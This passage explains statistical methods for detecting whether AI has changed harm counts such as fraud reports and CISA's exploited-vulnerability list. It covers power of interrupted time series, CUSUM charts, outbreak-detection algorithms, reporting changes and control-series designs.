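Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, published tables of this kind for people who evaluate tobacco, alcohol and drug policies. Their main tables assume a carry-over of 0.5, a change at the midpoint and no earlier trend. The figures below are the smallest changes that their simulations detected at least 80 per cent of the time. They are in units of the new noise that enters the series each period, before any carry-over.

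| Length of series | Step | Change of trend, per period |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| 100 points | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 200 points | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 400 points | 0.6 | 0.01 |

With ten times as much data, the smallest detectable step is three times smaller, but the smallest detectable change in trend is 25 times smaller. Extra months help much more with a change in trend because it keeps widening the gap between the series and its counterfactual. Waiting longer therefore helps most in detecting the gradual effects that AI is likely to have, provided that the earlier trend would have continued for that long without AI.

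The first row probably makes detection in short series look easier than it is. With 40 points, the simulated test detected a step of 0.1 in 17 per cent of series. A step that small is almost no change, so a sound test would have flagged little more than 5 per cent.

Linden's 2025 study simulated 10,000 series for each scenario, with lengths from 10 to 100 periods. Each series started at a level of 10, with new noise of 1 in each period. With a carry-over of 0.5 and the change at the midpoint, a step had to be 30 per cent of the starting level to be detected with 80 per cent power in a series of 20 periods, and 25 per cent in a series of 50. Results for 10 periods were erratic, and Linden advises caution with series shorter than 20 periods.

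The percentages in Linden's trend results appear to be slopes in units of the noise, although the study describes them as increases over the earlier trend. The earlier trend in the simulations is zero, so a percentage increase over it is undefined, and Linden's worked example uses a slope of 0.20 for a "20% weekly increase". The study reports that a 50 per cent increase is needed at 20 periods and 15 per cent at 60. On this reading, 15 per cent means that the series climbs by 0.15 each period, or 1.5 per cent of its starting level. The headline finding that a 5 per cent change of trend takes 5.8 to 8.3 years of monthly data to detect would then refer to a rise of half a per cent of the starting level a month.

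Detection time depends heavily on the noise in the series, as the same worked example shows. A medical practice with 500 billing units a week adopts an AI transcription tool, and Linden calculates that a slope of 0.20 would take 34 weeks to detect, half of them after adoption. That matches the general tables, which assume noise of 1 unit a week. If the billing units varied like an ordinary count, chance alone would move them by about 22 a week, and detecting the same slope would take roughly 150 weeks before adoption and 150 after. An analyst who uses published tables or default settings should first convert the noise of the real series into the units they use.

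Some of the power in such tables comes from tests that reject the null hypothesis too easily. Linden's 2025 study used Newey-West standard errors. Linden (2026), in *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors*, compared that method with Prais-Winsten on simulated data for one affected series and four controls, where each value depended on the previous two or three. Newey-West detected real changes in trend more often but also gave more false positives. When the dependence was mild and went back two periods, Newey-West gave false positives in 25 to 30 per cent of series with no change. When the dependence was strong, the rate rose with the length of the series and reached about 50 per cent at 100 periods. Prais-Winsten stayed close to the intended 5 per cent.

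The 2025 figures therefore probably understate how large a change must be to be detected. With a correct standard error, the 20-period series with a carry-over of 0.5 would need a step of about 37 per cent, not 30.

Published studies often lack the power to detect the effects they look for. In the real studies that Turner and colleagues reanalysed, the median step was 1.5 times the residual scatter. The arithmetic above implies that an analysis of a series with the median length of 48 points and the median autocorrelation of 0.2 would detect a true step of that size only about 60 per cent of the time.

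### Count data and the effect of the lag term

*Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2019) simulates counts directly instead of treating them as continuous measurements. It uses 200 simulated series for each combination of settings, with 18 to 96 points split evenly before and after the change. In Poisson series without carry-over, the test detected a step of 28 per cent in 15 per cent of series with 48 points and 50 per cent of series with 96. It detected a step of 65 per cent in 46 per cent of the 48-point series and all of the 96-point ones. These results would apply to series with roughly ten events a month or fewer, so they are a guide to rare harms and not to national fraud totals.

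Liu and colleagues also simulated overdispersed counts, using a negative binomial distribution with scatter of at least 71 per cent of the mean. In series of 48 points, the test detected a 2.7-fold increase 54 per cent of the time for these counts, compared with 98 per cent for Poisson counts.

Power in their Poisson series rose with the carry-over, which seems to contradict the findings above, but the carry-over made the change itself larger. The expected count each month depends on the previous month's count, so a step in one month also raises the next month's expected count, and the effect accumulates. With a lag coefficient of 0.5, a step of 28 per cent eventually grows to roughly 65 per cent. In 48-point series the test detected this step 42 per cent of the time, close to the 46 per cent for a 65 per cent step without carry-over. Autocorrelation in the noise still makes a change of fixed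 size harder to detect.

In their results, the combined test of step and trend probably gave many false positives in short overdispersed series. With 18 points, a small decrease and no carry-over, it rejected "no change" in 39 per cent of overdispersed series but only 6 per cent of Poisson ones. The overdispersed series were noisier, and more noise can't make a small decrease easier to detect.

### Rules of thumb and finer data

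Guidance on the minimum number of data points varies widely. Linden's 2025 study cites one rule of three points on each side of the interruption and another of eight, while Beard and colleagues cite a common recommendation of 50 to 100 in all. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a simulation study on learning losses during pandemic school closures, concludes that the design can work well with few points.

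These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the number of data points needed depends on how large the change is relative to the noise. If a known baseline of twenty reports a month rises by half, the change can be detected in two months. According to the school-closure study, the design also becomes difficult when there are several interventions or when effects over time are not linear. AI's effect on harm is likely to have both problems.

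Splitting the same period into more points does little to help detect a change, because a year of weekly reports covers the same frauds as a year of monthly ones. Linden suggests switching from monthly to weekly data when the study can't run longer, and Beard and colleagues suggest the reverse, averaging months into quarters to smooth out noise. If twelve independent months each have a standard deviation of 100, their average has a standard error of 29, and so does the average of the four quarterly averages. Weekly data can still help to estimate carry-over and to date an onset.

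### When AI-related harm is a small part of the total

If AI is involved in 5 per cent of cases and those cases double, the all-cause total rises by only 5 per cent. The time needed to detect a rise is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so halving AI's share makes the wait four times as long. The next table gives the wait to detect a doubling of AI-related cases in the total, assuming a known baseline and independent months.

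| AI's share of cases at the start | Monthly noise of 5% | Monthly noise of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 10% | 2 months | 7 months |
| 5% | 7 months | 25 months |
| 2% | 39 months | 155 months |

In the FBI's complaint data for 2025, 2.2 per cent of complaints carry the AI label. If the monthly total had noise of 10 per cent, it would take more than ten years to detect a doubling of AI-labelled complaints in that total. Among investment-fraud complaints, 6 per cent carry the label, and detecting a doubling would take about 17 months at the same noise. But a narrower category usually has more noise. The AI share is 2.7 times as large in investment fraud as in the total, so using the narrower category shortens the wait only if its percentage noise is less than 2.7 times that of the total. An analyst can compare the noise in old data before choosing a series.

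These waits are only as good as the label, which misses some AI use and includes some wrong guesses.

### Reading a null result

A finding of "no significant change" is informative only alongside the size of change that the analysis could have detected. Beard and colleagues recommend calculating this minimum detectable effect from the length, noise and autocorrelation of the data, and warn that the more common "post-hoc power" can mislead. Post-hoc power is the probability that the test would find an effect if the true effect equalled the estimated one. It adds no information beyond the p-value. A two-sided result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a post-hoc power of about 50 per cent whatever the series, and less significant results have lower post-hoc power.

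*Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) gives the general formula for the minimum detectable effect. It is the standard error multiplied by the sum of two values from the t distribution, one for the significance level and one for the power. For a two-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power, the sum is 2.8 with plenty of data and larger with few data points.

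For example, the fraud agency's segmented regression on eight quarterly averages has four coefficients, which leaves four degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.78 + 0.94, or 3.72. The standard error is about 44 reports a month for the step and about 19 a quarter for the change of trend, so the analysis could reliably detect a step of about 165 or a change of trend of about 71 a quarter. The regression showed no significant change of trend.

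Fraud may be accelerating, and it would be wrong to tell the minister that it isn't. A change of trend of 83 a quarter, the upper end of the interval, is compatible with the data, and by the fourth quarter it would have added 249 reports a month to an expected 1,165. The result rules out only ramps steeper than that. A useful report to the minister would give both figures and say how large a ramp would matter for policy. If a ramp that adds 10 per cent in a year would justify hiring staff, this analysis can't determine whether hiring is justified.

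The calculation can show that a design is weak before anyone runs the study. Beard and colleagues did it for an evaluation of Scotland's minimum alcohol price, with 160 months of hospital admissions before the policy and 20 after. They found that the design could detect a change in trend of 2.3 admissions per 100,000 people each month, and called this consistent with the observed effect. But by their own conversion, the observed fall of 4.1 per cent corresponds to only about 1.3 a month. With an effect of that size, this design would produce a significant result only about 35 per cent of the time, so a null result would be very weak evidence about whether the policy worked.

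A null result in an all-cause total is even weaker evidence about AI, because AI-related incidents are only a small share of the total. Suppose the FBI's monthly complaint total showed no significant rise over 24 months, with noise of 10 per cent and a known baseline. The analysis could reliably have detected only a rise of about 5 per cent or more. If 2.2 per cent of complaints involved AI at the start, AI-related complaints could have tripled without a reliably detectable rise in the total.

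## Watching a series as new data arrive

The detection times above assume one test, run after a number of months chosen in advance, but an agency that publishes monthly counts looks at them every month.

### Why an ordinary test eventually misfires

Suppose the fraud agency tests each new month's count against its baseline at the 5 per cent level. Even if nothing changes, the agency has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year and a 71 per cent chance within two years. The 5 per cent level is cautious for a single test, but an analyst who repeats the test often enough will eventually get a false alarm. A Bank of England paper, *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, makes the same point about economic data.

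The chance of a false alarm still grows with repeated testing, though more slowly, if each test uses the whole total since monitoring began instead of the latest month. With a two-sided 5 per cent test, the chance of having raised a false alarm is about 14 per cent after five tests, 25 per cent after 20 and 37 per cent after 100, and it keeps rising towards certainty. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, trace this to the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that a running sum of noise will, given unlimited time, cross any line drawn at a fixed number of standard errors.

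Some false alarms are unavoidable, so it is useful to know how often they come. The manual for the statistical software SAS uses the *average run length*, the expected number of samples before a chart signals. When nothing has changed, this is the average time between false alarms, which is 20 months for the monthly 5 per cent test. The average can mislead because the waits vary a lot. In this example, about half of them last 14 months or less.

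### The cumulative sum chart

The alarm lines in the opening example used only the latest month. Three successive months with 150 extra reports would never cross a line at 200, although together they are fairly strong evidence of a rise. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page, who worked on quality control in factories, proposed a chart that adds up such evidence. He called it the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

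running total = max(0, previous running total + this month's count − reference value)

The *reference value* lies between the old average and the raised average the analyst wants to detect. Before a rise, most monthly figures fall below it, so the running total keeps returning to zero. After a rise, most exceed it and the total climbs, setting off the alarm when it passes a threshold.

For counts that vary only by chance, the best reference value is

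(new average − old average) / (ln new average − ln old average)

With this choice, the running total measures how much better the recent counts fit the raised average than the old one. Resetting the total to zero discards months that favour the old average.

For normally distributed noise, the best reference value is halfway between the averages before and after the change. The fraud agency wants to detect a step of 180 reports against a scatter of 100, so it sets the reference value 90 above the counterfactual. With a threshold of about 280, the chart gives a false alarm once in 62 years and detects the step in 3.9 months on average, compared with 8.7 months for the single-month rule with the same false-alarm rate.

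The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting a real change grows linearly. Raising the agency's threshold from 200 to 300 makes false alarms about six times rarer and adds only 1.1 months of delay.

Gary Lorden, whose work *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reviews, studied the worst-case delay of such procedures in 1971. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) summarises the proofs that followed from Page's idea. They showed first that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare, and later that no procedure with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter one. The proofs assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, which an analyst of AI harm never has. If one month's count depends on earlier counts, the analyst should run the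 chart on forecast errors instead of raw counts.

*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice of target can substantially reduce the power to detect a change. The fraud agency's ramp, for example, adds 15, 45 and 75 reports in its first three months, all below the reference value of 90, so on average it adds nothing to the chart until the fourth month. With a lower reference value, the chart would respond sooner to the ramp but later to a large step. Lorden proposed a statistic that covers every change above a minimum size. Quality engineers have also run several CUSUMs at once with different reference values, which requires a higher threshold for each.

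Chu and colleagues' two monitoring procedures keep the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm at a chosen level, such as 5 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. This requires the alarm line to move outwards over time, so later changes take longer to detect. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) compares Page's resetting total with an ordinary total of everything since monitoring began. Page's version was more robust to the timing and size of the change, which suits AI harm, where nobody knows the onset in advance.

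### The KEV list in 2026

CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used suits a worked example because CISA dates every addition. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* gives monthly numbers that add up to 1,422 entries by the end of September 2025, the same total that CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* displayed at the start of October 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a separate count of CISA's file, matches the 0dayNews figures for every month from January to October 2026. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) has 30 additions for August instead of 31, a difference too small to matter here.

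In 2025 CISA added 245 vulnerabilities, an average of 20.4 a month. For an analyst who wants to detect a 50 per cent rise, to 30.6 a month, the formula gives a reference value of 10.2 / ln 1.5, or 25.2.

| 2026 | Added | Added minus 25.2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 17 | −8.2 | 0 |
| February | 28 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| March | 26 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| April | 31 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| May | 21 | −4.2 | 5.2 |
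| June | 23 | −2.2 | 3.0 |
| July | 26 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| August | 31 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| September | 43 | 17.8 | 27.4 |
| October | 36 | 10.8 | 38.2 |
| November | 44 | 18.8 | 57.0 |

If the counts varied only by chance, a threshold of 11 would give a false alarm about once in 40 years. When the running total reaches 11, the recent counts are 86 times as probable under the raised average as under the old one. The total passes 11 in September.

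The KEV counts vary more than they would by chance alone, however. Their variance was 2.3 times the mean in 2025 and 1.8 times the mean across 2023 and 2024. If the variance were three times the mean, a threshold of 11 would give a false alarm about every 20 months. Each extra report would then provide about a third as much evidence, so the analyst would need a threshold about three times as high. At 33, false alarms come roughly once in 30 years, and the running total crosses the threshold in October. The higher threshold delays the alarm by only one month here because the rise was so large. A rise of exactly 50 per cent would take between six and seven months to cross 33, compared with about three months to cross 11 if the counts varied only by chance.

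These false-alarm rates treat the 2025 average as exact, but it comes from only 12 months and has a standard error of about 2. If the true level was 24, a threshold of 33 would give a false alarm about every four years instead of every 30, which is a serious weakness of a one-year baseline. But the list grew by 38.5 a month from August to November, far above 24, so I don't expect a better baseline to remove the alarm.

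The chart also gives a rough date for the change, the month after the running total last stood at zero, which is February 2026 for the KEV list. But from February to July, CISA added an average of 25.8 vulnerabilities a month, almost exactly the reference value, so the total hardly moved. The large rise came in August and September.

The alarm detects a change but doesn't identify its cause. In May, CISA (2026) released a new online form to make it easier for organisations to nominate vulnerabilities for the list. In June, CISA (2026) replaced the patching rules for federal agencies that rely on it. The running total would climb in the same way whether attackers exploited more flaws or CISA heard about more of them. KBY Technologies notes that a sharp slowdown in additions without a drop in attacks would suggest a change in how CISA works, and the same reasoning applies to a speed-up without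 a rise in attacks.

### Setting the threshold from costs

According to the SAS manual, an analyst can design a CUSUM by choosing average run lengths, choosing error probabilities, or minimising costs, which the manual calls economic design. For a public agency, costs are the most natural starting point, because the agency then has to state what an alarm is for.

Suppose the fraud agency expects one real step of 180 reports every five years. Each fraud costs its victim 1,000 dollars on average, and a prompt response would prevent a third of the extra ones, so a month's delay costs 60,000 dollars. The expected cost over five years is

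(60 / months between false alarms) × cost of a false alarm + months of delay × 60,000

A false alarm might cost $12,000 if an analyst only has to spend a week or two reading reports, but $300,000 if it moves a team of investigators off other cases.

| Threshold | Months between false alarms | Months of delay | Five-year cost, cheap alarm | Five-year cost, expensive alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 1.9 | $141,000 | $781,000 |
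| 150 | 69 | 2.4 | $154,000 | $405,000 |
| 200 | 173 | 3.0 | $184,000 | $284,000 |
| 250 | 430 | 3.5 | $212,000 | $252,000 |
| 300 | 1,065 | 4.1 | $247,000 | $263,000 |

The best threshold in the table is 100 for the cheap alarm and 250 for the expensive one. An agency could sensibly apply both to the same running total, having an analyst start reading reports at 100 and sending in investigators at 250.

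The inputs are guesses, and the guess about how often real changes occur is the weakest, because there is little history of AI-driven harm to base it on. The best threshold isn't very sensitive to them, though. A tenfold error in either cost, or in the expected time between real changes, moves it by about 130 reports. The calculation assumes that the agency knows the counterfactual and that months are independent, so the real false-alarm rate will be higher than the table shows.

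### What disease surveillance does

Health agencies have run automatic alarms on large numbers of series for decades. The best-known is the algorithm that Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996 for England and Wales. For each disease, it estimates this week's expected count from seven weeks around the same time of year in each of the previous five years. It fits a regression that allows for a trend and for overdispersion, and gives less weight to past weeks that look like outbreaks so that they don't raise the alarm limit. If the count exceeds that limit and there have been at least five cases in the past four weeks, the system flags the disease for an epidemiologist to examine.

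The original algorithm gave too many false alarms. A 2013 revision, usually called Farrington Flexible, uses every week of the past years, with seasonal terms, and gives less weight only to the more extreme weeks. It also leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline, so that an ongoing outbreak doesn't raise the baseline and become harder to detect.

*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested the original algorithm against two newer versions on 2,304 diseases with at least eight years of data. For 1,345 of these diseases, there were never five cases within four weeks, so none of the algorithms could raise an alarm. Among the other 959, the original's false-positive rate was typically about twice that of the newer versions. The rate rose with the usual number of cases, which is a concern for anyone monitoring large fraud totals. However,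 the diseases with the fewest cases produced the most false alarms in total because there were so many such diseases.

*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, a simulation study, found no method good enough for reliable monitoring of a large system. The improved Farrington algorithm raised few false alarms but missed most outbreaks. Methods that caught most outbreaks, including a version of CUSUM, raised so many false alarms that they could overwhelm the epidemiologist in charge. These results depend on the settings and software packages the study used.

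Malaria data from Ethiopia show how much an algorithm's settings alone can affect its results. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* tested 234 algorithms and variants, including 205 variants of Farrington's algorithm, on 30 events in 2019. It also generated random alarms for comparison.

| Method | Events caught | Caught in time | Alarms that were true | Alarms |
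|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrington variant C2 | 40% | 7% | 100% | 16 |
| Farrington variant C3 | 73% | 37% | 74% | 39 |
| Farrington variant C4 | 83% | 53% | 51% | 63 |
| Farrington variant C1 | 100% | 77% | 26% | 156 |
| Random alarms in 20% of weeks | 90% | 70% | 17% | 233 |

About a quarter of the alarms from the variant that caught every event were correct. That is not far above the share for random alarms, which caught 90 per cent of events because they went off so often. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of alarms. Thirty events in one year are too few to rank similar variants, but the trade-off across the table is too large to be chance.

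The best choice of algorithm also depends on what the agency counts as success. For daily health data, *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* found that Farrington Flexible had the highest sensitivity, meaning that it signalled on the largest share of outbreak days. RAMMIE, a method designed for daily counts, detected more outbreaks at least once, typically two or three days earlier, but signalled less consistently afterwards. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, a review, advises designers of monitoring systems to decide which measures matter for their purpose. An agency watching for AI-driven harm probably needs early warning more than repeated confirmation, provided someone looks at the first alarm.

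Hospitals have had similar trouble with false alarms. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* applied six algorithms to hospital infections. In nine of 42 tests on infections that were constantly present, the algorithm raised too many false alarms, and six of those nine tests used Farrington's algorithm. A CUSUM designed for overdispersed counts missed two of seven sporadic outbreaks, while every other method caught both.

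### Late reports and revised entries

The newest month is usually incomplete, even on the KEV list. The November count was 39 on the 26th and 42 on the 27th, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* lists two more entries that CISA added on the 30th, which brings the month to 44. The running total would have passed both thresholds anyway, but in a borderline month the late entries could easily have changed the result.

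Dating entries by when CISA adds them also makes the series lag behind the attacks. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of exploitation, so flaws disclosed this autumn may join the list later. Other sources are far slower. Abraham and colleagues found that news reports of self-driving incidents came 170 days after the event on average. A monthly chart of those incidents would mostly show events from about half a year earlier.

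One solution for fraud reports is to count only those that arrive within 30 days of the fraud, in old months as well as recent ones. The months are then comparable without a correction for missing reports. The chart is somewhat noisier because it uses fewer reports, and it will show a false rise if people start to report faster.

Published entries can also change. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* has tracked CISA's list and two European ones since 21 October 2026. By 24 November it had recorded 46 additions, two edits and two removals. An analyst who keeps a dated copy of the data behind each month's decision can rerun the chart on the revised figures and tell whether the method or the data caused a missed alarm.

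### Baselines that follow the ramp

Many monitoring systems update their baseline as new data arrive, because a fixed one goes out of date. But an updated baseline can hide a gradual change by rising along with it. Suppose the fraud agency compares each month with the average of the previous 12, and AI raises the count by a further 15 reports each month. Those 12 months are on average 6.5 months old, so the current count settles at about 98 reports above the baseline. After three years AI is adding 540 reports a month, but the gap is still smaller than one month's ordinary scatter. If the baseline includes a trend, as Farrington's does, the gap shrinks towards zero as the model fits the new slope.

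Leaving the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline helps detect an outbreak that lasts a few months, but it does little to detect a gradual rise that lasts for years. It is safer to run one chart with a baseline fixed at a period before AI could plausibly have affected the numbers, and a second chart with an updated baseline to detect sudden changes. The fixed chart will eventually raise an alarm for reasons unrelated to AI, such as population growth, so the agency needs to review it every year or two. The agency should give a written reason for any reset, because routinely updating the baseline would erase the change it is looking for.

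### Many series watched together

Suppose the agency watches 50 categories of fraud, each with a chart that gives a false alarm once in 40 years on average. Together the charts produce a false alarm about every ten months. Raising every threshold would delay real alarms, so the agency can instead apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure each month to the p-values of all 50 running totals. This controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among that month's alarms. It doesn't limit how many false alarms accumulate over the years, so the agency still needs to know the average time between false alarms across all 50 charts.

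AI might raise many categories slightly instead of one sharply. If 25 independent categories each rise by half their usual scatter, no single month in any one category looks unusual. The average of the 25 rises by 2.5 times its own scatter, which a chart would catch quickly. Real categories share some noise, so the gain is smaller, and an alarm on the pooled average should first prompt a check for changes in reporting.

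### Fixing the rules before the data come in

The KEV example suffers from selection bias. In December 2026, an analyst choosing a 2025 baseline and a 50 per cent target already knows that the counts rose in the autumn, so the stated false-alarm rates no longer apply.

The date of the alarm depends heavily on the baseline. CISA added 15.5 vulnerabilities a month across 2023 and 2024. With that baseline and the same 50 per cent target, the reference value is 19.2, and the running total passes 11 in March 2025 and 33 in March 2026, which is 18 and seven months earlier, respectively, than with the 2025 baseline. Someone who wanted to link the alarm to a particular AI model could pick the baseline that gave the date they wanted. Starting the baseline before 2023 would be a mistake, because CISA was filling the list with older vulnerabilities, adding 291 in November 2021 and 226 in March 2022.

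Before monitoring starts, the agency should therefore write down the source, the baseline, the reference value, the threshold and the day of the month it will read the count. It should also write down who will examine an alarm and what they will check first. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate for judging the state of AI risks, and proposed that panels of experts decide using the models' output. That fits the experience of disease surveillance, but it leaves room for experts to explain away an inconvenient alarm. Requiring a written explanation of every alarm within a month, including those the panel dismisses, would at least make it possible to see how often the panel was right.

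## Separating AI from other changes at the same time

An alarm on the fraud agency's chart shows only that reports no longer follow their earlier trend. AI may be the reason, but other things changed in the same months, and the analyst has to work out how much of the rise each could explain.

### The usual rivals

| Rival explanation | How it raises the count | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New reporting system | Victims find it easier to report, or more organisations file | Launch dates, advertising, who filed |
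| Changed definition | Staff count cases they used to leave out or file elsewhere | Counting rules, neighbouring categories |
| Budget and staff | More staff clear a backlog or look harder | Headcount, processing times |
| Economic cycle | People have more money to invest, or more debts | Local employment |
| Other technologies and habits | Crime follows people to new shops, platforms and payment methods | Transaction volumes |
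| Publicity about AI | Victims report calls they would once have ignored | News coverage, share of reports with no loss |

Even clarifying a definition can change a count substantially. In April 2025 the Home Office reminded English and Welsh police that a thief who threatens a shop worker commits robbery. According to ONS, Britain's national statistics office, recorded robberies of business property then rose by 67 per cent in the year to June 2026. That raised total robberies by 10 per cent, although robberies of personal property fell by 7 per cent.

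Changes in people's habits can affect the figures just as much. Action Fraud, then the British portal for fraud reports, recorded 312,035 offences in 2019/20 and 398,022 in 2020/21, according to Police Professional's *‘Substantial’ rise in fraud and hacking during coronavirus pandemic*. Lockdowns had moved shopping online, and that year ended more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The figure fell to 299,046 in the year to March 2025, according to the ONS, which is below the pre-pandemic level. An analyst whose baseline began in 2020 would probably have found that fraud fell after ChatGPT's release.

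US evidence gives little support for blaming a rise in total fraud on the economy. Raval and Rosenbaum's *The Cyclicality of Fraud* compared complaints from ten databases with employment across American states and metropolitan areas. It estimated that a 1 per cent rise in employment goes with a change in total complaints of between −0.51 and 0.23 per cent. A 2 per cent fall in employment would therefore move the total by about 1 per cent at most.

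The total combines large movements in opposite directions. The elasticity with respect to employment was 2.76 for investment scams, −1.84 for identity theft and −5.55 for complaints about debt collection. If employment fell by 2 per cent, investment-scam complaints would fall by about 5 per cent, while identity-theft complaints would rise by about 4 per cent and debt-collection complaints by about 12 per cent. This matters for AI because victims mention AI most in investment fraud, which also grows when employment rises.

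These estimates assume that a victim's willingness to complain doesn't depend on the local economy. The model gives each year its own level, which removes any effect a national recession has on all places alike. The estimates therefore reflect only local booms and slumps, and national ones could have a different effect.

### A new portal in the middle of the series

Britain replaced its fraud reporting portal just as AI fraud was becoming a public concern. City of London Police's *Report Fraud service goes live with full public launch in January 2026* (2025) dates the switch from Action Fraud to Report Fraud to 4 December 2025. The second change was a radio and social media campaign with the slogan "Every Report Counts", which began on 19 January 2026, according to Ashton Hayes Parish Council's *Report Fraud launches* (2026).

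The switch changed what the police counted as well as how victims reported. Before it, as ONS explained in April 2026, only frauds that the public reported directly counted as crimes. Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, passed on some of their members' cases as intelligence. Cifas now passes on every case that could be a crime, and those that meet the Home Office rules count as crimes. In the figures for the year to June 2026, this adds 405,990 offences to the 348,944 reported by the public. Without an adjustment for this change, the number of "fraud crimes" would appear to more than double across the switch.

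The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* had warned that the new system could break the series, and for a time it did. The police stopped supplying recorded fraud data while they aligned the old records with the new, and the April bulletin contained none.

When the figures returned in October, direct reports of fraud from the public were up 15 per cent on the year. ONS attributes some of the rise to the new reporting system. The portal was open for 209 of the year's 365 days, so a step of about 26 per cent in reporting on 4 December would produce the whole rise even if the number of frauds had not changed. Monthly counts could help distinguish a step on that date from a steady climb. But an advertising campaign followed six weeks later, so they could hardly separate the effect of the portal from the effect of the publicity.

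A better check is a measure that doesn't depend on the portal. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a sample of people about crimes against them, whether or not they reported them. It estimated 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, up 11 per cent. If the survey is right, most of the 15 per cent rise in reports was real, and reports per fraud rose by only about 4 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the survey asks about the previous twelve months and so mostly covers frauds from before the switch. A single correction factor also wouldn't work for everything in the portal, because its count of computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses, rose by 9 per cent while the survey's estimate rose by 23 per cent.

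The survey addresses rival explanations that involve changes in reporting. It does not account for the economy, new payment methods or other non-AI causes of fraud itself. For those, the analyst needs a counterfactual from another source.

### Borrowing a counterfactual

A control series supplies one. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in the control from the change in the series that AI could have affected:

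effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose the fraud agency's monthly reports of impersonation fraud, which AI can help with, rise from 400 to 580, while its reports of forged-cheque fraud, which AI can't help with, rise from 200 to 230. The estimated effect of AI is 180 − 30, or 150 reports a month. The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI the two series would have changed by the same amount.

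"The same amount" can mean the same absolute increase or the same percentage increase. If both series would have grown by the same percentage, impersonation fraud would have reached 460 without AI, and the effect is 120. The data can't show which assumption holds after the onset, though an earlier period in which both series grew may show which one held then. The two assumptions give different answers whenever the series start at different levels, so a control of similar size is worth looking for.

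A control series also has noise of its own. If the two series are equally noisy and their noise has a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is 2 × (1 − r) times that of one series, so subtracting the control makes the result noisier when r is below 0.5. This may be acceptable, because a noisy estimate of AI's effect is usually more useful than a precise estimate of the combined effect of AI and a new reporting form.

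*Synthetic control* combines several series into one control when no single series is good enough. Each candidate gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. The method chooses the weights so that the weighted average tracks the exposed series as closely as possible before the onset. If one region averages 800 reports and another 1,200, equal weights give 1,000, which matches the agency's old level. If the regions later average 880 and 1,260, the counterfactual is 1,070.

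This method assumes that a mixture of controls that tracked the series before AI was introduced would have kept tracking it without AI. The assumption is more convincing after five years of close tracking than after one, because with many candidate controls and few months of data, some mixture will fit by chance. Analysts usually judge the result by repeating the analysis as if each control had been the one exposed to AI, then ranking the gaps between the actual and predicted series. With three controls there are only four gaps to rank, so the p-value can't go below 25 per cent.

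A *Bayesian structural time series* (BSTS) model forecasts the counterfactual:

count = slowly changing trend + season + b × control series + noise

A Bayesian structural time-series model estimates each component of a series from the months before the onset, then projects the series forward with an interval that widens as the forecast gets longer and less certain. With several candidate controls, it starts by assuming that most are useless and keeps those that predict well. The method suits seasonal series like fraud, but the forecast is reliable only if the relationship between the series and its controls stays the same after the onset.

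All three methods need controls that AI does not affect. If AI also raises the control series, the methods subtract part of the effect they are meant to measure.

### Outcomes and dates that should show nothing

A *negative-control outcome* is one that the other possible causes would affect but AI could not. Frauds that victims report more than five years after the event are a good candidate for the agency. Any such fraud reported in 2026 happened before 2022, so today's chatbots cannot have caused it, but a new portal or a scare about scams could easily prompt the victim to report it.

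Suppose reports of these old frauds rise from 40 to 44 a month when the portal opens. If the portal raised all reporting by the same 10 per cent, the expected count rises from 1,120 to 1,232, and only 68 of the 180 unexplained reports remain. But the 10 per cent estimate is based on small numbers. With a year of data on each side of the opening, and allowing only for chance, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 24 per cent. That range includes both no portal effect and one large enough to explain all 180 reports. The calculation also assumes that the portal encourages late reporters as much as prompt ones.

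A *placebo date* is a false start. The analyst reruns the whole analysis as if AI had arrived at a time when it hadn't, and should find nothing. Brogly and McElroy's headline study, with its changes at the dates of models that journalists had hardly used, was a test of this kind that failed. Running many false dates also gives a p-value:

(1 + false dates with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of false dates)

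Placebo dates, which are false start dates for AI's effect, show whether the method gives false positives on this kind of series. The test needs at least 19 of them to reach 5 per cent significance, and they should be far enough apart that they don't share most of their data, which few AI-related series allow. Placebo dates can't detect another cause that arrived at about the same time as AI, such as the collapse of FTX shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

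### The petition site that launched its AI tool in stages

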